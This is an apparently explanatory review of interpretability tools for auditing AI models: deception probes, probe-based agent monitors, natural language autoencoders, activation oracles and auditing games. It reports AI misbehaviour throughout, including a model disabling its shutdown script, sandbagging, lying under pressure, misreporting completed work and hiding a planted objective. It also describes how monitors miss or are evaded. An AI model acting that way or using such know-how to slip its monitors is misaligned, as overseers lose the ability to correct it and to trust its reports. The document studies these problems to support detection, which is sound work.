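In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a broader conclusion from these results and announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests that researchers can run on current models and score objectively. In one such task, researchers give a model a hidden goal and test whether investigators who do not know the goal can find it.

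The team used its own work on SAEs as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error for a given sparsity, without knowing how low the error needed to be or what an SAE with that error could do. It learned much more from trying to use SAEs for a task. It concluded, like the reply above, that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that someone who already knows what they want to study does better to build a data set for it.

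There were other reasons for the change. Reconstruction error showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and tool use, which existing methods handled badly, and to show behaviours worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested.

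The team recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it does not look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Of the methods Anthropic tried for suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, including SAEs, the best was a steering direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

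Neel Nanda, whose team made the change, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. If he is right, auditors will not be able to certify a complete explanation of a frontier model, though they could still make narrower claims.

### Objections to the change

One critic, commenting on Google DeepMind's announcement, argued that the most important scientific advances, such as Newton's and Darwin's, are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their applications. The team had anticipated this objection and conceded that it might be true. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. But they think researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so a new researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem.

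Leo Gao, who led the SAE work on GPT-4, defended the older goal of full understanding a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares such understanding to a software debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, while each external test gives only a little information. He expects this advantage to matter most when two explanations fit the same behaviour, as with a model that is scheming. Understanding why a safety method works should also help people predict when it will stop working on a new kind of model.

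Gao thinks researchers can measure progress in ambitious work too. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, where a channel is a small part of a head. But the team did this in models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, and he only expects the approach to extend to existing ones. He reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can devise.

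A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal is attainable even in principle, because answering any question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that a deeper understanding might hold up better than a practical tool under the repeated use in training that Amodei warned against.

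The comparisons with simpler methods also have critics. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability work carries burdens that outside testing avoids, and that judging both by the same results favours methods that change behaviour over methods that produce understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a compromise in which an AI assistant is trained to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, but is forced to pass what it learns through a short list of human-readable concepts.

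Google DeepMind acknowledges that success on a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The same problem affects the comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the reasoning was informative, and the dense probe for harmful requests worked because people could label the examples. A model that concealed its aims might provide neither informative reasoning nor examples that people could label, so an auditor could not assume that the method that did best on these tests would also do best on such a model.

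## How well probes detect what they were trained to detect

Google DeepMind's dense probe for harmful requests outperformed sparse autoencoders (SAEs), especially on unfamiliar prompts. Probes are most relevant to one of the four statements an auditor might sign, that a monitor catches a stated share of cases. To make that claim, an auditor has to choose the property, collect labelled examples, pick the layer and tokens to read, fit the classifier, set a threshold and test the probe on new kinds of data. Some of these choices barely affect the score, but others can make a good detector worse than chance.

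### Training on the intention to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a deception probe that later studies often use as their starting point. It targets the intention to deceive, since a model can also say something false by mistake. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consists of pairs of examples containing the same statement, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The model is told to pretend to be an honest person in one example and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers supply the statement themselves and discard the activations on its last five tokens, which could reveal whether it is true. The probe then has to tell the two examples apart by the effect of the instruction.

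Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in settings where the model wrote its own answers. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests like these. Seth and Sankarapu cite a detection rate of 95–99% at a 1% false positive rate from the same work. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and follow-up work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

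Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got much worse results. The average AUROC across ten sets of honest and deceptive answers was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 when the prompt openly asked for a lie, but 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. In one false alarm, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation. The model truthfully answered a question about software faults, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

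### The choices that change the score

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings to see which mattered. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. The results were similar for Llama 3.3 70B.

The Gemma experiment covered only three layers, so it may understate how much the layer matters. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared two layers further apart, one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1. They trained linear probes on direct lies and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a new probe trained on half of each test set. This probe read the deeper layer after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

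| What the model lies about | Earlier layer | Deeper layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

On the multiple-choice questions, two auditors who picked different layers would disagree about whether the probe worked. In the last row, the probe usually gave lies lower scores than honest answers. An auditor could get a good detector by reversing the scores, but would need labelled lies of that kind to know this. The last column suggests that the activations contain enough information to detect most of these lies, and that the training examples led the probe to detect something other than lying.

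Natarajan and colleagues tried to fix this by writing instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Picking the best of these probes for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they needed the test results to pick it. In a fairer test, they generated data for each kind of deception and used the probe designed for it, which beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases. An auditor who knows what kind of deception to look for can therefore benefit from a specialised probe, but should certify it only for that kind.

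Other studies also found that scores depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), several probes scored 1.0 on familiar data, but none exceeded 0.722 on two new sets combined. One of the new sets paired identical answers with different instructions, as the training data did, and the best score on it was 0.992. The best score on the other was 0.706. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies.

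Spontaneous lies, which a model tells without being instructed to lie, seem to make better training data for probes than instructed lies. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive and collected the lies it told. A probe trained on these lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed lies. A probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on other spontaneous lies.

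### More data and larger probes

In the largest test so far, *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. They trained four kinds of probe on nine open-weight models. The two most complex kinds combined activations from several layers and many tokens.

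To monitor an AI agent, researchers inserted a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and used the difference between the probe's two scores. Anything in the transcript that affects both scores equally cancels out.

In the SHADE-Arena tests, some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task alongside their main job. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the transcript without the agent's reasoning. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the agent Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in the side-task phase than the language model Kimi K3 did. Scores were still rising when the researchers ran out of training data.

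The language models were not given the agent's system prompt, which can affect the activations a probe reads. But steps before the agent began its side task counted as harmless, so a probe could not score well just by detecting that the agent had secret instructions.

Two other choices probably made the results look better than they would in an audit. The researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test data, to give a false-positive rate of 1%. On a second, longer set of tasks, they asked specifically about a "hidden side task", because less specific questions caused false positives. An auditor would not know what to ask about. The 1% rate also applies to each step, so if false alarms were independent, an honest agent that took 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one.

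Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could detect from the transcript alone. They used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, a setting in which earlier probes had failed. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. A simpler method worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 versus 0.908 for the probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. An auditor could do this without access to activations.

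One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt identified a free-tier user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, which may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, a probe that works correctly could still miss a goal that appears only under a persona the auditor never triggered.

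### When a false statement counts as a deception

All these scores depend on having the right labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack confirmed examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve some end. A model that says something false may be doing something else:

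- **Following a learned reflex.** Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- **Playing a role.** A prompt from the honesty test MASK casts the model as a guard hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with dialogue and stage directions, as if writing fiction.
- **Saying what it now believes.** When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept to this under ordinary questioning. The prompt may have changed its belief about itself, in which case it was not lying.

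If a data set labels role-play as deception, a probe can score well by detecting role-play. An auditor could then learn little from its score about how well it would detect a model that was really trying to mislead its developers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Most of their examples contradict something stated earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, which makes them easier to label. But the method leaves out true statements that are misleading. Smith and colleagues add that identifying a known falsehood still requires knowing what the model believes.

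Researchers could also take labels from written reasoning in which the model states that it intends to deceive. But a detector that only recognizes explicit admissions could then score perfectly, a problem Google DeepMind noted with proxy tasks.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday computer tasks under various kinds of pressure and checked the models' reports against records of their actions. One agent had to forward a return label to a user's friend but could not read the file. It created a text file with the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. The record proves that the report was misleading, but it does not prove what the agent intended.

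Even under pressure, such cases were rare in some of the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra produced few, and Claude Opus 5 produced none that the judge could clearly confirm. Zhang and colleagues had to add invented dialogues to the training data for two of their three types of deception. They also trained their probes on the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The results therefore show what probes on a second model can detect in a transcript, not whether probes can detect deception in the activations of the model that wrote it.

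An auditor may have only a few confirmed examples of the behavior a probe is meant to detect. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC by about 0.05. Adding a few positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. The dishonesty examples came from the MASK benchmark, so some of them may have been role-play rather than dishonesty.

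### One bad transcript in 10,000

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at a strict threshold. Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.979, but detection rates of only 56.8% at 2% false positives and 18.9% at 1%. If the scores for each class had followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have given a detection rate of about 71% at 1% false positives.

Even a much better detector can overwhelm its reviewers, as in the earlier example with 100 deceptive responses in a million. Let $p$ be the share of transcripts that are bad, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

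$$\text{false alarms per true alarm} = \frac{f\,(1-p)}{r\,p}$$

If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will produce about 105 false alarms for each true one (0.009999 / 0.000095). Perfect detection would reduce this only to about 100. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce it to about 10.5, and cutting it to 0.01% would reduce it to about one.

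To be 95% confident that a probe's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, an auditor would have to run it on about 30,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

A cheaper solution is to have a language model check whatever the probe flags. Suppose the language model keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. Out of a million transcripts, the probe flags 95 bad ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The language model reduces these to about 90 and 100, and has to read only about 1% of the transcripts. This assumes that the probe and the language model make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a harmless transcript that looks suspicious could fool both.

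### Production probes for Gemini

Google has applied this approach to a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect prompts asking the model for help with cyberattacks. Because attacks are rare, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing the detection threshold. A different weighting could have changed the threshold and therefore both error rates.

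The main difficulty was long prompts. The team trained its probes on about 3,200 shorter prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. It then tested them on attacks hidden among computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe averages a linear score over all $n$ tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot x_t$$

If an attack takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it gets only one nine-thousandth of the weight in the average. This probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

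Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves that problem, but a single misleading token among a million can then trigger a false alarm. As a compromise, the team chose a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. The last row of the table is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
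|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Highest-scoring window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The new design solved most of the problem with long prompts but did little to improve detection of attacks rewritten as stories. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. An auditor could therefore report a miss rate anywhere from 2% to 42% for the same probe at the same threshold, depending on the kind of attack tested. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

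The choice of random starting point mattered less than the probe's design. The team trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. On average, this reduced the weighted error by less than one percentage point, while the difference between the best and simplest designs was about four points.

The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.0%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It costs so little because it reuses activations Gemini has already computed while processing the prompt. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty in these comparisons is large. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

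### Detecting a property and changing it

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only a correlation. Smith and colleagues note that a deception feature could cause deception or be a by-product of it. A by-product would still be useful to a monitor as long as it reliably accompanied the deception.

Luikham's experiments show that the token where a probe detects a behaviour poorly can still yield the best direction for controlling it. On the last token of the prompt, just before Llama began its answer, a probe could barely predict whether a spontaneous lie would follow (AUROC 0.604). Probes worked much better on the answer itself, but the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the difference-in-means direction, computed at that token using instructed lies, turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into answers that a judge model rated as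 honest, compared with 35% for random directions. These percentages are imprecise because there were few fabrications to test. AxBench found a similar mismatch between detection and steering for linear probes.

An auditor who uses the best detector as a steering direction and sees no change in behaviour could wrongly conclude that steering cannot affect whatever causes the model's deception. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a successful probe has found the cause, and so expect it to keep working after the model changes. Training a model against a probe can make the probe less effective, because the model may stop producing the signal the probe detects but keep the behaviour.

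A model's deceptions may also share no common signal for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any part of it representing that tactic. If a model's deceptions arose in a similar way, a probe could learn to recognise the examples in its training set and still have nothing to detect in a new case of deception.

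## Tools that describe activations in plain text

A probe tests for one thing, which someone has to choose in advance, and returns a number. Text readouts instead give an auditor sentences to read. The best known is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026). Anyone can read an NLA's output, so its accuracy matters a great deal.

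### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one token would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and produces a guess at the original activation. Training reduces the error

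$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation (scaled to length 1), $z$ is the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess.

Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** A plain copy of the model has never met an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4.
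2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes new descriptions and earns a higher reward the smaller the reconstruction error. It also pays a penalty for drifting away from its earlier way of writing. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions at the same time. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The method takes a lot of compute. The second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips for Gemma-3-27B, an open model. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor would have to choose which parts of a long agent transcript to examine. Each NLA also covers only one layer.

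### Why the text need not be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss does not require the description to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in English, but neither checks whether they are correct.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can establish that a verbaliser's text means what a human reader takes it to mean. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "refuse" and "comply" in its text, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) stay the same, but a human reader learns the opposite of what the text originally said.

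The proof shows only that such private codes are possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), however, found codes in all five standard training runs on small models whose true content was known. In those runs, the reconstructor relied on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of.

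Dingeto found a different weakness in Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing a specific claim to a false one noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses some claims that do matter, so the true share is probably higher. Still, the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the gist of the text, and an invented name or number lowers it only slightly.

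A description can also identify an activation correctly but be wrong about what it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a hypothetical example of a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The verbaliser mentions these words and says the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of those words alone. If the description instead said that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would fall only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

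### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is also a language model that takes activations as input, but it answers a question about them, and its training uses questions with known answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's system prompt, such as what tone it asks for;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive;
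- requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

Training the oracle penalises wrong answers directly, which NLA training does not. But this works only for questions whose answers researchers already know, and nobody can supply a large set of correct answers about what a frontier model is hiding. The oracle therefore has to generalise from simple questions to questions about what the model is hiding.

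Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles, which describe activations in plain text, on models that give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

An auditor's question can skew an oracle's answer. If the auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. An NLA isn't given a question, so if it mentions Russian, no question suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The oracles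 were trained on narrow data, which probably made both problems worse.

Both tools carry another risk when they share a base model with the target. Denamganaï cites research showing that such readers often report information stored in their own weights instead of information stored in the target. An auditor who asked about a dangerous fact could get a correct answer that came from the reader, not the target.

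### Steering with an edited description

If a description captures something the model uses, editing it should give a direction that changes the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave a steering direction:

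$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z_{\text{original}})$$

Adding this direction at the line break made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not change the rhyme in this model.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction might simply have made that word more likely. In a second test, which avoided this problem, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and the resulting direction produced more odd numbers than a random direction did. The model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through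 Anthropic's public interface.

They take the result as evidence that the NLA captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On either reading, steering tests only the edited words, not the rest of the description. The NLA's description of the couplet, for instance, also quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

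### Three tests of evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, so an auditor would want to know when this happens, even if the model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 by picking 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and generating a description for each token. A language model then checked whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. The language model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

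Because nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

| Change | Comparison | Measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or real use | 16 evaluations against real conversations | Above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations; 4% on internal coding sessions |
| Steering | Adding or subtracting a direction for "this is a test", on six evaluations | Rose or fell as expected on all six |
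| Realism | Original prompts against more realistic rewrites, on 11 evaluations | Equal or lower on all 11, with several differences within the noise |

On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never said it suspected a test. This is good evidence that the descriptions pick up something the written answers leave out.

It is less certain what the NLAs pick up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. In the steering test, the verbaliser may also have been partly describing the direction the researchers added, because they added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads.

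The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't estimate how often the model believes it is being tested, because they depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 sampled tokens and 39% with 500, for the same model.

Sampling can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model voiced suspicion. The voiced suspicion took up a small part of a long answer, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it. The 5% line is also rough. The 4% for coding sessions comes from two of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations, and so small a sample is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

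An auditor could report that one evaluation gave a clearly stronger signal than another. But a score near zero would not justify certifying that the model mistook the test for real use.

### How often the claims are false

Some claims in a description are about the text the model was reading, so an auditor can check them against that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check such claims from the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. About 64% of claims about themes were right, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations were. The wrong claims were usually still related to the subject of the text. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

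The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. When they compared descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations are similar, so a verbaliser can repeat the same mistake on each of them. The researchers tested this approach only on claims about the text, while an auditor would mostly want to use it on claims about the model's reasoning. They recommend confirming anything important by another method.

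More training does not seem to make the descriptions more reliable. In Anthropic's training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). In the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, since a correct statement about what the model was planning might have no support in the text.

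The same descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only the description could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also tried a different reward, based on how well a description helps to recover an activation from a noisy copy. With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, which is still a majority, with little loss of information overall.

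### Starting from false summaries

The warm start depends on summaries that Claude wrote. A 2026 experiment that Denamganaï cites tested what happens if those summaries are wrong. Researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries. For the other, they told Claude to write statements related to the text but entirely false.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
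| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A claim counted as plausible if another language model judged it true of the text. This is easier to check than whether the claim was true of the model's computation.

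Reinforcement learning removes some kinds of bad text. When the researchers added the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed to every summary, the NLA dropped it in fewer than 100 training steps. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, and when it does, the reward doesn't train the NLA to drop it.

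A few accurate words may also account for much of the FVE. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

The researchers used one small, fairly old Qwen model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used for that model. Even their ordinary NLA was far less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, at 0.61. The accuracy figures for Qwen may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on frontier models. But the result does show that an auditor cannot use a high FVE as evidence that the descriptions are true.

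### Telling a true account from a near miss

A description with many errors could still help an auditor choose between two accounts of what a model was doing. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model read the NLA's description and picked the account that best matched it.

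For Qwen, the true account beat a false one 61.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. With a description taken from a different conversation, it still did so 56.3% of the time, because some false versions were recognisable on their own. The right description therefore closed only 12% of the gap between 56.3% and a perfect score for Qwen, and about a quarter of the equivalent gap for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself closed nearly all of the gap. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, scoring 85.7% for Qwen.

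An auditor who has the transcript doesn't need an NLA for claims like these, but an NLA would be more useful if it revealed facts about the model's processing that the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and established whether the hint had caused the answer by running the same question without it. A linear probe on the activation could partly predict whether it had, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87. The NLAs described the question and its topic, but none of their more than a thousand descriptions mentioned the hint. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, though its prompt was the general request "Describe this text" rather than a question about hints. All the readings came from the point just before the model wrote its answer, so descriptions of other tokens might have mentioned the hint.

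## Trials on models with planted behaviours

Auditing games are the closest researchers come to measuring how often a whole investigation misses a flaw. In these games, one group plants a flaw in a model and another investigates without knowing what the flaw is. The accuracy of a single probe or text readout doesn't give this miss rate, because the investigators, who may be people or AI agents, also decide what to examine, use several tools and reach a verdict.

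### A hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, the model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate, while others were harmful, such as avoiding telling users to visit a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

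*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a miss rate well, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same teams could not try again, because by then they knew the answer.

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same audit many times, starting afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate how well the agent works, because the researchers had developed it on the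 same game.

### What the tools added to the training data

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. But the sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have succeeded because it was trained on the same data. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the text used to train the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE served mainly as a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents. An auditor would need those documents to train such an SAE, and could then search them directly instead.

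The researchers therefore repeated the game with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trained only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigating agent because it did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

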